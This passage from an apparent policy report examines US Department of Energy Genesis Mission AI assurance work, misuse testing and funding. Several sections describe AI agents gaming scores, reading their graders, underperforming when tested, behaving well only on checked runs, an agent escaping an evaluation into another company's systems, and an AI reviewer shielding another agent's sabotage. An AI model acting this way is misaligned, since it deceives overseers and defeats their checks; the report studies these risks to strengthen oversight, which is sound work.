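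The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce continued after the change of administration. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

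CAISI is now the main point of contact for AI companies that want the government to test their models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

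Testers from other agencies can join these evaluations and give feedback through TRAINS. The national laboratories can take part this way, but NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations they joined. The companies' agreements are with the Commerce Department, so the laboratories depend on Commerce for access to models through TRAINS.

### Who pays

Genesis pays for some security research, including ModCon's attack-and-defence agents and the cybersecurity topic in its main grant call. Most of the efforts described above began with other money or staff:

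| Work | Start | Money or staff | Link to Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISER | 2023 | Oak Ridge, with several partner agencies | Older than Genesis |
| NNSA tests of Claude | April 2024 | NNSA | Older than Genesis |
| Los Alamos study with OpenAI | 2024 | Laboratory-directed research money | Older than Genesis |
| TRAINS | November 2024 | Its member agencies | Older than Genesis |
| Nuclear classifier | By August 2025 | NNSA, the laboratories and Anthropic | Older than Genesis |
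| Chandler | About 2025 | NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program | Separate budget |
| Mjölnir | April 2026 | The department's cybersecurity office and Livermore | The department says it advances Genesis |
| Homeland Security partnership | July 2026 | No sum announced | Part of Genesis |

Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with the department when it described its Genesis partnership. Some of the older efforts may have received Genesis money since, but all of them started without it.

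NNSA also has new money for testing from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. The fund awarded it $28.4 million for a project that started in December 2025. According to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, limited computing infrastructure had prevented NNSA from evaluating models quickly for nuclear threats. The award also covers wildfire monitoring and software for radiation emergencies. If the three parts were equal, about $9.5 million would go to AI, including some for building NNSA's own models.

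NNSA's publicity about Genesis focuses on developing AI and using it to build hardware. In response to the order, NNSA asked industry about developing AI for classified work, preparing data and improving models. In June 2026, it presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it had designed with AI and taken to flight testing unusually fast (NNSA, 2026). Misuse testing seems to have stayed outside the programme, perhaps because it was already being done elsewhere. This separation protects the testing from Genesis deadlines but also excludes it from the programme's growth.

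### What the disputes of 2026 changed

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (AP, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The company had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled it a supply chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

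The department has apparently not announced what the review decided. Read literally, an order to stop using Claude would also stop NNSA from testing it, since testers have to run the model. The classifier could keep running because it is on Anthropic's systems, but without NNSA nobody could check it against classified information or update the list of warning signs. The order could have left the government knowing less about a model that millions of people use.

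The courts have not settled whether the Pentagon can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a judge in California called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule, that lets the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This could also affect national laboratories, because they do a good deal of work for defence agencies.

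Other parts of the government treated Anthropic differently. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban on Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). But Commerce had its own dispute with the company in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

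The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, changed the arrangements for testing more clearly than the dispute with Anthropic did. It set up a secret process for measuring how well models can hack and a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government early access to the most capable ones. The order assigns this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's cyber agency, in consultation with Commerce and others. The Department of Energy is not listed, though "other agencies" may help as appropriate. The order does not change who tests models for nuclear and biological risks, but it gives hacking tests, the newest and most urgent kind of misuse testing, largely to agencies other than the Department of Energy.

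NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the models. The four centres it names as examples are all outside the department, though the department's laboratories also seem to be candidates, since nearly all of them have the same legal status. In September the government had still not published the scheme's framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

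### How misuse testing differs from misalignment research

In November 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). This is a serious failure of the chatbots' safeguards, but it is a finding about misuse, because the investigators supplied the harmful aim.

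One could object that the developers wanted their models to refuse, so a model that helps is pursuing something they did not intend. There is some truth in this, and better training might fix both problems at once. But the two need different experiments. Suppose NNSA tests a model that sorts alarms from radiation detectors at a port:

- To test for misuse, a weapons expert poses as a smuggler and asks the model how to get past the detectors. The expert then judges whether the advice would work.
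- To test for misalignment, an honest operator asks the model to sort the alarms and rewards it for having few false ones. The testers then check whether it hides real alarms to improve its score.

A model could pass the misuse test because it knows nothing about smuggling and still hide alarms, or it could sort every alarm faithfully and still be far too helpful to a smuggler. Anthropic treats these subjects separately in its documents. The table of contents of an earlier safety report, for example, lists tests for sabotage in one chapter and nuclear risks in the next.

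The practical requirements overlap much more. Both experiments need a secure place to work, more access to the model than an ordinary customer gets, and people who understand radiation detectors. To test for misalignment, testers would want both a version without safeguards and the version operators will use, along with the latter's written reasoning and, ideally, its activations. The weapons laboratories have the staff and buildings, and Chandler has given them some practice in moving sensitive model weights between sites.

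Misuse tests also depend on the model answering as well as it can. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 weapons questions correctly but deliberately gets 50 of those wrong because it detects that it is being tested. The testers would record a score of 10 and might call the model nearly harmless. Removing the model's safeguards would not correct the score if something other than the safeguards caused the wrong answers, so NNSA's testers have a direct interest in methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

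Tests of hacking ability have already produced evidence about misalignment. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity evaluations.

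## Autonomous agents, self-improving models and misalignment

The models in those incidents were working as agents, and Genesis is preparing to run very large numbers of agents. Misalignment could arise in the programme wherever an agent is trying to raise a score and has some control over how that score is produced. A surrogate model can contribute by supplying the score. The laboratories have written a good deal about supervising agents but much less about agents that pursue the wrong aim.

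### A framework for thousands of agents

ModCon's common agent framework helps scientists build agents and run them on the Department of Energy's computers and instruments. Ian Foster of Argonne leads the team, which has seven members from Argonne, Oak Ridge and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Slides from the department describe a system for running thousands of language models, agents and tool calls at once.

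The framework relies on two software packages, LangGraph and Academy. LangGraph arranges an agent's reasoning into steps that a person can inspect and repeat. Academy keeps agents running on machines at different sites and passes messages between them. It also gives each agent its own identity and a set of authorised actions (Chard, 2026, *Building Scalable Agentic Systems for Science*). For example, an agent that analyses X-ray images might be allowed to read the detector's files but not to move the beam.

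Permissions of this kind limit the damage an agent can do, whatever its aims, but they don't limit what it uses an allowed action for. An agent permitted to change a reactor's temperature can do so to make a better product or to fool a detector.

In March 2026 the framework's documentation, agents4science's *Deployment patterns from local execution to autonomous systems*, rated how far each capability had come:

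| Capability | Planned scale | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running agents across several sites | Several computing resources | Mature |
| Sending many requests to language models in parallel | 1,000 to 10,000 streams | Prototype |
| Enforcing policy when agents use tools | 100 to 1,000 tools | Work in progress |
| Coordinating agents under shared governance | 100 to 1,000 agents | Emerging |
| Keeping agents running with their own memory and goals | Days to months | Emerging |

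The third row covers tools that are "expensive, stateful, or dangerous". Scientists could therefore run agents across several laboratories before the controls on dangerous tools were ready. Software teams often build in this order, and the controls may be ready by now, but a research group in a hurry could easily start with what already works.

The framework's developers also expect people to direct less of the work. Foster (2026), in *Agentic AI & Science*, predicts that agents will replace people as the main users of research infrastructure. Pauloski, Chard and Foster (2025), in *Agentic Discovery*, argue that human decisions, including which objectives to set, increasingly limit the rate of discovery. These decisions may cause delay, but setting an objective also gives a scientist a chance to notice that a score is a poor substitute for the real goal. If one agent writes the objective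 for another, the problem may go unnoticed.

Large networks of agents also make mistakes harder to trace. Chard lists debugging and reproducibility as difficulties when agents coordinate without a central scheduler. A paper funded by the department's computing research office, *ControlA* (Gueroudji, Mallick et al., 2025), warns that an agent's misleading output can spread silently through a workflow and corrupt later results.

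### How APEIRON keeps a model up to date

Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes the whole consortium as building "self-improving AI models". The system that does this, APEIRON, is more modest than the phrase suggests. Ana Gainaru of Oak Ridge leads its nine-member team. APEIRON works in a loop:

1. It monitors a model while a scientific workflow runs.
2. It looks for drift, which is a change in the incoming data or in the model's accuracy.
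3. When it detects drift, it triggers retraining on newer data.
4. It continues to monitor the retrained model.

In April 2026 APEIRON was working, but the team had not finished deploying it at scale. By July, scientists at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory in California, had tried it on historical data from a free-electron laser, which makes very short X-ray pulses. Miskovich, Roussel and colleagues (2026) report in *LUME Ecosystem Updates* that APEIRON detected a change in the machine's behaviour and retrained the surrogate to match. Because the data were old, a bad update could not have affected the laser. The team also plans to link its accelerator models to a system of agents, and an update could then influence what an agent does.

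A model retrained to adapt quickly to new conditions may lose accuracy on old ones. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity.

A drift alarm also doesn't show what caused the drift. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026), a study of metal 3D printing, an alarm went off although the researchers had introduced no new disturbance. The printer's nozzle had risen as the part grew, so the model was predicting conditions outside its recent training data. Retraining was a sensible response in that case.

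Retraining the surrogate would be a poor response to a broken sensor. Suppose a meter at the laser starts to read 5 percent too high, so that a pulse of 1.00 millijoules registers as 1.05. The surrogate still predicts 1.00, and the discrepancy sets off the alarm. After retraining on the new readings, the surrogate predicts 1.05 and its measured error falls almost to zero. The monitor records a success, but the discrepancy that could have led someone to the faulty meter is gone.

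APEIRON keeps a model accurate at a job that people have chosen. None of this work involves AI designing its successors, although the 2025 law's phrase "self-improving" could cover either activity. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the more ambitious kind, in which agents rewrite the software that turns a language model into a research agent. New versions are kept or discarded based on a numerical grade.

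Selecting agents by score could favour ones that are good at cheating. The researchers tested for this on a type of programming task not used for selection. The original agent gamed its score in 55 percent of cases, and two successive later versions did so in 39 and 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for a human-designed version. The decline is encouraging, but the researchers could not identify which rewrites caused it, and cheating might increase in another series of agents.

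### An agent that learns to raise a reading

Consider an agent that controls the temperature of a small chemical reactor and receives a reward for the measured yield. The detector estimates yield from how much light the liquid absorbs. Above about 80 degrees the reaction also makes a by-product that absorbs the same light:

| Temperature | True yield | Added by the by-product | Detector reading |
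|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 58% | 1 | 59% |
| 80°C | 70% | 2 | 72% |
| 95°C | 66% | 12 | 78% |
| 110°C | 60% | 25 | 85% |

Up to 80 degrees, each change that raises the reading also raises the true yield, and a scientist who checked the agent's early work would find it excellent. Above 80 degrees, the reading no longer tracks the true yield, but the agent's score keeps rising. The agent settles on 110 degrees, where the reactor makes a seventh less product than it did at its best.

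Like the agent that heated a faulty light sensor, this one may have found the trick by chance or may understand it, and the readings would be the same either way.

If the laboratory's surrogate model were continually updated with this detector's readings, it would soon predict 85 percent at 110 degrees, and that prediction would seem to confirm the agent's result.

Physical replication might expose the problem, depending on how the laboratory measures the yield. A second run at 110 degrees with the same detector gives 85 percent again, but purifying and weighing the product gives 60 percent.

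Provenance records, which log the data, settings and software behind each result, are less likely to help at first because every entry in them is true. They would show if an agent had altered the detector's calibration file, and someone who had a reason to look could use them to reconstruct what happened.

Expert review depends on what the expert knows and sees. A chemist who knows about the by-product would immediately ask for a second measurement, but one who sees only the best result, with a correct note that heat speeds up the reaction, might well accept it.

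Weighing is the best of these checks, but an agent could pass it by behaving differently when it expects to be checked. If the laboratory weighs the product of every twentieth run, an agent that has learned the schedule could run those at 80 degrees and the rest at 110. The weighed samples would match the detector's readings to within two points, the records would be accurate, and an expert who compared the samples with the readings would conclude that the detector is reliable. To notice the problem, the expert would have to compare the temperatures of weighed and unweighed runs.

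Choosing the samples at random after the runs have finished would largely solve this. If the agent had inflated the yields of 30 percent of the runs, ten random samples would include at least one of those runs 97 percent of the time. But even random checks fail if both measurements share a flaw. If the by-product crystallised along with the product, the scales would weigh it too. Replication, records and review would all support the wrong yield, and the laboratory might discover the mistake only when the product failed in use.

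### Oversight in the laboratories' plans

The need for a second, independent measurement is also a theme of *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for autonomous laboratories so far. The department's computing research office paid for the two-year roadmap, which Oak Ridge published in July. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that AI can now produce possible discoveries faster than people can verify them.

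The main example is an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new materials. Later analysis found that many were ordered versions of known, disordered materials. The automated analysis of the materials' structure fell below an expert's standard, and one compound was already in the training data. The robots worked properly. This was a failure of correctness, but a misaligned agent would benefit from the same habit of treating a pipeline's output as a discovery.

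The roadmap recommends checking high-consequence actions against "independent measurements that the agent does not control". It also recommends matching an agent's freedom to the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions, and extending it only as evidence of reliability builds up. The reactor agent might choose temperatures within a tested range on its own but need approval to use a solvent that could damage the equipment.

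Progress on such plans has been slow. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues rate six of the 14 milestones in a 2025 roadmap as partly achieved, seven as open and one as redefined. They add four more, on verification, reproducibility, screening of physical experiments and agent identity. They briefly mention misaligned objectives among the risks of working alongside self-driving laboratories, but set no milestone for addressing them.

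Oak Ridge has since described a working system. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 40-day experiment, funded by the department's biological research office, on 360 pennycress plants exposed to nickel. Cameras photographed the plants in a greenhouse, and a model on the Frontier supercomputer measured them. An agent on the American Science Cloud answered biologists' questions about the results. It replaced about twelve hours of manual analysis and made the answers available while the plants were still growing.

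On 3 May the leaf area of five plants fell by more than 30 percent. The agent suggested that the watering had failed, technicians watered the plants, and four of the five had recovered by the next day. The agent could not control the water, so a wrong diagnosis would have done little harm.

The system includes several forms of oversight. A biologist must confirm the agent's plan before the agent starts a new analysis on the supercomputer. A provenance service records the agent's decisions, its exchanges with language models and the code it runs. This recording adds less than 1 percent to the running time. The agent can also check a report against these records, though Rosendo and colleagues acknowledge that a model reviewing its own output has "blind spots".

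One of the paper's sample answers shows why a person still has to read the results. When asked for the five plants with the largest leaves, the agent described the top plant as "well above the control plants", which had received no nickel, and inferred strong tolerance. The top plant's leaf area was 110.2 square millimetres, less than 2 percent above the 108.3 of the larger of the two control plants in the same table. Confirming the agent's plan would not have prevented this mistake, because the plan was fine. The paper gives response times but no error rate for the agent's answers.

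In October, DeBardeleben of Los Alamos considered what laboratories would be for if machines did most scientific reasoning. He argues that mathematics and software work that uses public information could be done anywhere, so a laboratory's instruments, protected data, legal authority and ability to take responsibility for decisions would matter more. He wants every consequential action to have a named owner in the institution, even when no person chose the individual steps.

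DeBardeleben also sees a limit to human supervision. A team of agents can make thousands of decisions between two visits from a supervisor, and checking them all would remove most of the benefit. Tired reviewers may start approving everything. He therefore wants controls outside the agent that can pause it at machine speed, and a separate review before any result enters the scientific record. In the reactor example, that review would keep the agent's 85 percent from becoming an accepted result, however hot the agent ran the reactor.

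### How often research agents game their scores

Research agents already behave like the agent in the reactor example, at least on computers. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that agents gamed their scores without being prompted to in 30.5 percent of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent of attempts at narrow ones.

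*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes in more detail a case in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote programs for a cloud scheduling problem. Some of the programs searched the running software for the functions that were grading them, used those functions to test several answers, and submitted the best one. Programs that cheated this way typically scored above 0.015, compared with at most about 0.01 for those that didn't.

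The researchers found this by reading the programs, then discarded everything that scored above 0.015. That was reasonable for their purposes, but a laboratory could not safely do the same, because a cut-off keeps any cheat that scores modestly and discards real breakthroughs. In the reactor example, rejecting every yield above 80 percent would catch the agent at 110 degrees but miss it at 95.

None of these figures comes from a national laboratory's own agents, and the rates depend heavily on the tasks. But they show that gaming is common enough to measure with a few hundred attempts, so a laboratory could study it without waiting for a rare accident.

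### Laboratory research on misalignment itself

Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 for laboratory work on deception, scheming or reward gaming found one paper that discusses the alignment of agents at length. There may well be more, because the searches did not cover the department's archive of research reports, the laboratories' websites, award lists or news coverage. Classified work would not appear in any of these places.

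*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) names no funder. Its central example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent might get the program to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, adding artificial damping or switching off a diagnostic, but any of these could also hide the physical problem that caused the failure.

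The risk to their career deters scientists from doing this knowingly. DeBardeleben argues that training an agent to behave well cannot fully replace that deterrent, since an agent has no career to lose. He recommends dividing the work so that one process proposes a change, another criticises it, a gate holds sensitive changes for approval, and a third process carries them out in a restricted area. An auditor later looks for patterns, such as a series of small changes that each weaken a test.

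DeBardeleben's argument is about how to organise a laboratory, and it includes no experiment. He doesn't measure how often agents loosen tolerances or how many of those changes a critic would catch. He largely accepts the objection that he is only renaming the ordinary safety practices of computing centres, but he thinks those practices are what agents need.

PNNL has a related programme called "assured autonomy", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a ‘Storming Phase’ Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). In January, the laboratory was assembling a team of specialists in autonomous experiments. It wants autonomous systems to be reliable, safe and trustworthy. That goal could include work on misalignment, but it fits work on correctness and security at least as well.

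### Are laboratory agents narrow enough?

Many engineers would say that ordinary checks are enough for a laboratory agent because it does a limited job with limited tools, and there is good evidence for this. Huang and colleagues found about a tenth as much gaming on narrow tasks, and the Oak Ridge agent could waste computer time or mislead a biologist but could not touch a plant. Narrow permissions, reversible changes and independent measurements also work without anyone having to determine an agent's actual goals.

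The opposing view is that an agent inherits the faults of the model inside it. The Department of Energy offers Genesis researchers a collection of scientific skills written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though they can be used with other tools. Each skill gives the model instructions for a particular job but doesn't replace the training that shaped how the model responds to a score.

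Both sides could cite the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben blames the containment, because the agent was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it and OpenAI had made it less likely to refuse requests. But nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to look for the answers on another company's computers, and better containment would have prevented the damage without removing the agent's tendency to do so.

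Inherited faults also weaken the engineering checks. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change once in 100 actions and a separate reviewer misses one harmful change in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one action in 1,000 causes harm. If the reviewer runs on the same model and misses nine in ten of the agent's harmful changes, nine actions in 1,000 cause harm. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an AI reviewer declined to report an agent's sabotage because it shared the agent's objection to the task. Using models from different companies should help, but they often learn from similar data.

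The engineers' view is probably right about APEIRON and about agents that answer questions from published data. It is much less convincing for an agent that runs experiments for months and chooses its own measurements, because that work resembles the open-ended tasks on which agents cheat most. The common framework still rated such long-lived agents as "emerging" in March, so the laboratories have some time to test them first with planted faults. Oak Ridge's provenance service already records most of the data such a test would need, so the laboratories would mainly have to supply staff and instrument time.

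## How much Genesis money reaches assurance research

The Department of Energy announced roughly $700 million in Genesis awards in the programme's first year, of which perhaps $6 million to $9 million is for projects whose main purpose is AI assurance, most of them in security. No project title on the main award lists is about misalignment. The estimate excludes testing within other projects, which could easily cost more than all the dedicated projects combined.

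### The first year's awards

Genesis had no defined budget when Trump launched it, according to Scientific American, so the department's award announcements are the best guide to its cost.

The first, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), came in December and covered over $320 million for the American Science Cloud, ModCon, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 "foundational AI" awards for preparing data and building models in particular sciences. ModCon's share was $30 million over two years, which the department lists as a single award led by Argonne. The department also published a list of foundational and robotics awards totaling $87 million. After ModCon and the listed awards, about $200 million remains for the science cloud and any awards missing from that list.

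In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, 87 of them led by laboratories, from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Most are small, nine-month awards of $500,000 to $750,000. The big exception is Prometheus, a three-year, $60 million nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). In October the department added 12 larger awards and six small ones.

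| Announced | Awards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Science cloud, ModCon, foundational AI, robotics | Over $320 million |
| July 2026 | 278 projects | $200–270 million (estimate) |
| October 2026 | 12 larger projects | $159 million |
| October 2026 | 6 small projects | $3–5 million (estimate) |
| Total | | About $680–750 million |

The July estimate assumes that every project except Prometheus is a small award. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that Gil put the research awards at over $250 million, which is consistent with the estimate. The Department of Energy counts 297 projects for July and October, but 278, 12 and 6 add up to 296. Selection in July only opened negotiations, and the department could still withdraw an award before paying anything.

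Two other well-known sums overlap with this total, so adding them to it would count some money twice. The $150 million that Congress appropriated in 2025 helped pay for the December awards. The department offered $293.76 million in its grant call for the July and October awards. Those awards come to at least $360 million, so the department may have found extra money or may be counting on future budgets for the three-year projects.

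### What the $5 billion covers

The White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis on the same day as the 278 projects, and that figure can easily be mistaken for the projects' total funding. Gowder, writing for the technology-policy group SSTI, described the 278 awards as "totaling up to $5 billion". That would be an average of $18 million each, at least 24 times the value of a small award.

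The $5 billion is a total for more than 15 federal agencies, which are contributing data and research facilities as well as research awards and funding calls, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The announcement gives no breakdown, but AIP reported some likely parts: over $1.5 billion from the Defense Department, most of it for fiscal year 2027, and over $100 million from NASA over the next few years. Adding the Department of Energy's $250 million for research awards still leaves about $3 billion unaccounted for.

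The Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners have committed a further $800 million through the Genesis Mission Consortium. None of this is federal funding, and some of it is in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits.

The department's assurance grants equal less than 0.2 percent of the $5 billion, but this figure may understate the share that goes to assurance research. The $5 billion also includes money for NIST and the Pentagon, which may spend some of it on assurance research.

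### Reading the award lists

The July list from the Department of Energy (2026) gives each project's title, lead scientist and institution. A project counts as mainly about assurance if the subject of its title is one of the five questions about an AI system. It counts as containing an assurance task if its title includes something like error bars alongside a scientific goal. ModCon's title mentions no assurance task, but the project has evaluation and safety teams, so it belongs in the second group.

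| List | Projects counted | Mainly assurance | Assurance task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational AI and robotics, December 2025 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| ModCon, December 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 278 | 12 | 11 | 255 |
| Larger awards, October 2026 | 9 of 12 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 319 | 12 | 12 | 295 |

The December list has 31 entries but only 28 different projects, because one called OPAL appears four times, once for each laboratory involved. The nine October awards are for subjects such as fusion, enzymes and particle accelerators. One is about error correction in quantum computers, not in AI.

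Most of the 12 projects that are mainly about assurance concern security:

| Question | Projects | Lead institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 9 | Argonne; Old Dominion; North Carolina State; the universities of Arizona, Arkansas, Hawaii, North Carolina at Charlotte, North Dakota, and Texas at Arlington |
| Correctness | 2 | Johns Hopkins; University of North Carolina at Charlotte |
| Explanation | 1 | Purdue |
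| Misuse | 0 | |
| Misalignment | 0 | |

The Arkansas project, among the clearest examples, aims to make AI models for power grids resistant to attack. North Dakota has a similar project for models that manage batteries. North Carolina State is developing agents that defend other agents in scientific workflows. Argonne's SPOTTER-AI, the only one of the 12 projects led by a national laboratory, uses provenance records to trace threats. Other projects address correctness. A Johns Hopkins project aims to have AI write verified physics code, and one of the two Charlotte projects has agents manage errors in scientific computing.

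Two of the 12 are borderline. Purdue's project concerns the provenance of scientific foundation models' outputs. Tracing an output to its sources helps explain it, but could also expose planted data. Charlotte's other project, GATEKEEPER, uses AI to protect isolated computing systems, so it arguably secures the computers rather than the AI.

Five of the 11 projects from July with an assurance task are meant to produce uncertainty estimates, including a Sandia model of fluid flow and a Livermore cosmology project. The other six include an interpretable model of metal fatigue, verifiable agents for cooling data centres, and a two-armed laboratory robot with safety checks on its movements.

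A search for words such as "robust" or "safety" would give different results, because those words don't always describe AI. The University of California, Santa Barbara, is working on "robust extraction" of critical minerals, and the University of Nevada, Reno, is using agents to prepare a safety case for a nuclear waste repository. Other readers might also group a few projects differently. Sandia's "Agent Bayes", a foundation model for statistical reasoning, may well deal with uncertainty, although its title doesn't mention testing.

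Laboratories lead three of the 23 July projects with any visible assurance content. They would lead about seven if they led the same share of these as they do of all 278 July projects. They may be doing more of the assurance work than their number of lead roles suggests, because each small team needs partners from at least two of three groups: laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories take part in the July projects.

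The small share of assurance projects roughly matches what the department asked for. The call had about 99 focus areas, according to Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission*. Six of them, or about 6 percent, dealt most directly with trust, while assurance projects made up 4 percent of the July projects. The focus areas best suited to misalignment research didn't mention it. The award list can't show whether scientists proposed such research and were turned down, or never applied.

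### NNSA's AI projects

The weapons laboratories lead 23 of the July projects. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, counted 13 led by Los Alamos and Sandia, and Livermore leads the other ten. But NNSA was not among the offices behind the grant call, and the projects cover subjects such as fusion, water and quantum computing. NNSA's own Genesis awards are separate, and PNNL's website lists them under their own heading. Congress also gave NNSA $115 million for AI in the 2025 law.

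For NNSA, the White House describes challenges rather than individual awards:

- designing weapon components faster, using agents and validated simulations
- discovering and qualifying new materials for nuclear weapons
- tracing nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source

All three count as neither, because each is meant to answer a question about weapons or nuclear material. "Qualifying" a material means showing that the material is fit for use, not that the AI is. Even so, NNSA would almost certainly have to check the work of any agents it used to speed up the certification of a warhead part. Some of that checking would be AI assurance, but outsiders could not see how much was spent on it.

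### From counts to dollars

If the 12 dedicated projects receive $500,000 to $750,000 each, they would get $6 million to $9 million in total, about 1 percent of the first year's awards. The 11 projects from July that include an assurance task would add between $1 million and $2 million if they spend a fifth of their money on it. A laboratory leads only one of the dedicated projects, which accounts for less than $1 million.

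These sums could change a lot next year, when the department decides which small projects will receive three-year awards. If it picks one in ten at random, there is a 28 percent chance that none of the 12 will continue. But larger awards range from $6 million to $15 million, according to Mississippi State University, so a single success could double the money for dedicated assurance projects.

### An illustration: ModCon's safety team

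ModCon's safety and security team is the part of Genesis most clearly responsible for the safety of AI models. A simple calculation gives an idea of the money it might receive, though this is an illustration and not a reported budget:

1. ModCon has four core teams. If they divide the $30 million equally, each gets $7.5 million.
2. One of them, Baseline Capabilities, contains six groups, including safety and security. If they also divide their money equally, each gets $1.25 million.
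3. Over two years, that is $625,000 a year.
4. As a share of the $320 million announced in December, $1.25 million is about 0.4 percent.

The evaluation group would get the same amount, so the two together would receive 0.8 percent.

Real budgets may be quite different. Teams that build models for particular sciences may take part of the $30 million before the core teams divide the rest. A group that needs full-time engineers costs more than one that meets to agree on standards. Supercomputing centres may provide computer time without charging ModCon, and laboratories may pay some salaries from other budgets.

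Dividing the money by headcount changes the result, mainly because the core teams differ in size. The safety group has eight members, the evaluation and self-improvement groups have nine each, and the agent group has seven. If the remaining two groups have eight each, the safety group makes up 8 of the 49 people in its core team, and its part of the $7.5 million hardly changes. But the best-practices team, another core team, has only 23 members. If the other two core teams are also that size, ModCon has 118 people, and the safety group's share is about $2 million, or 0.6 percent of the December total.

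Headcounts also treat part-time members as full-time ones. Two million dollars over two years comes to about $127,000 a year for each of the eight members, which probably would not pay for a full-time researcher after laboratory overheads. Any of these sums would also have to cover the group's work on security, uncertainty and explanation.

### What titles and abstracts hide

OPAL's title describes a platform for autonomous laboratories to speed up biological design and does not mention assurance, but Oak Ridge's OPAL experiment on pennycress plants included several forms of oversight. The University of Alabama's only project on the July list is "AI Agents for HEP Simulations and Analysis Operations" (HEP is high-energy physics). It is probably the Genesis award that funded HEPTABench, the particle physics benchmark with checks for cheating.

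Testing of this kind could cost far more than the dedicated projects. The Department of Energy wants the systems from its 37 foundational awards to be "robust, reliable, and rigorously validated". If all the Genesis projects spent 5 percent of their money on testing AI, the total would be about $35 million, roughly four to six times the estimate for the 12 projects. Prometheus alone would match the low end of that estimate if it spent a tenth of its budget on testing. The 5 percent is an assumption, but it shows why 1 percent is a poor estimate of all assurance spending.

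Hidden testing is less likely to concern misalignment, because many of the projects build surrogates or other models that have no aims. The most likely exceptions are projects that use agents, which about 40 of the July titles mention. Another possible exception is a Los Alamos project that uses "measurement-based reward functions" to train AI to turn scientific problems into code. If the model learned to increase its reward without solving the problem, the team would have to deal with misalignment, even if the project's title didn't mention it.

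Projects can also involve less assurance research than their titles suggest. A project on "trust" might produce a better login system, and an "interpretable" model might come with a chart of which inputs mattered.

The grant lists exclude classified work because the call required publishable research. They would not show any test of whether an agent deceives its operators while designing a weapon part, or the budget for such a test.

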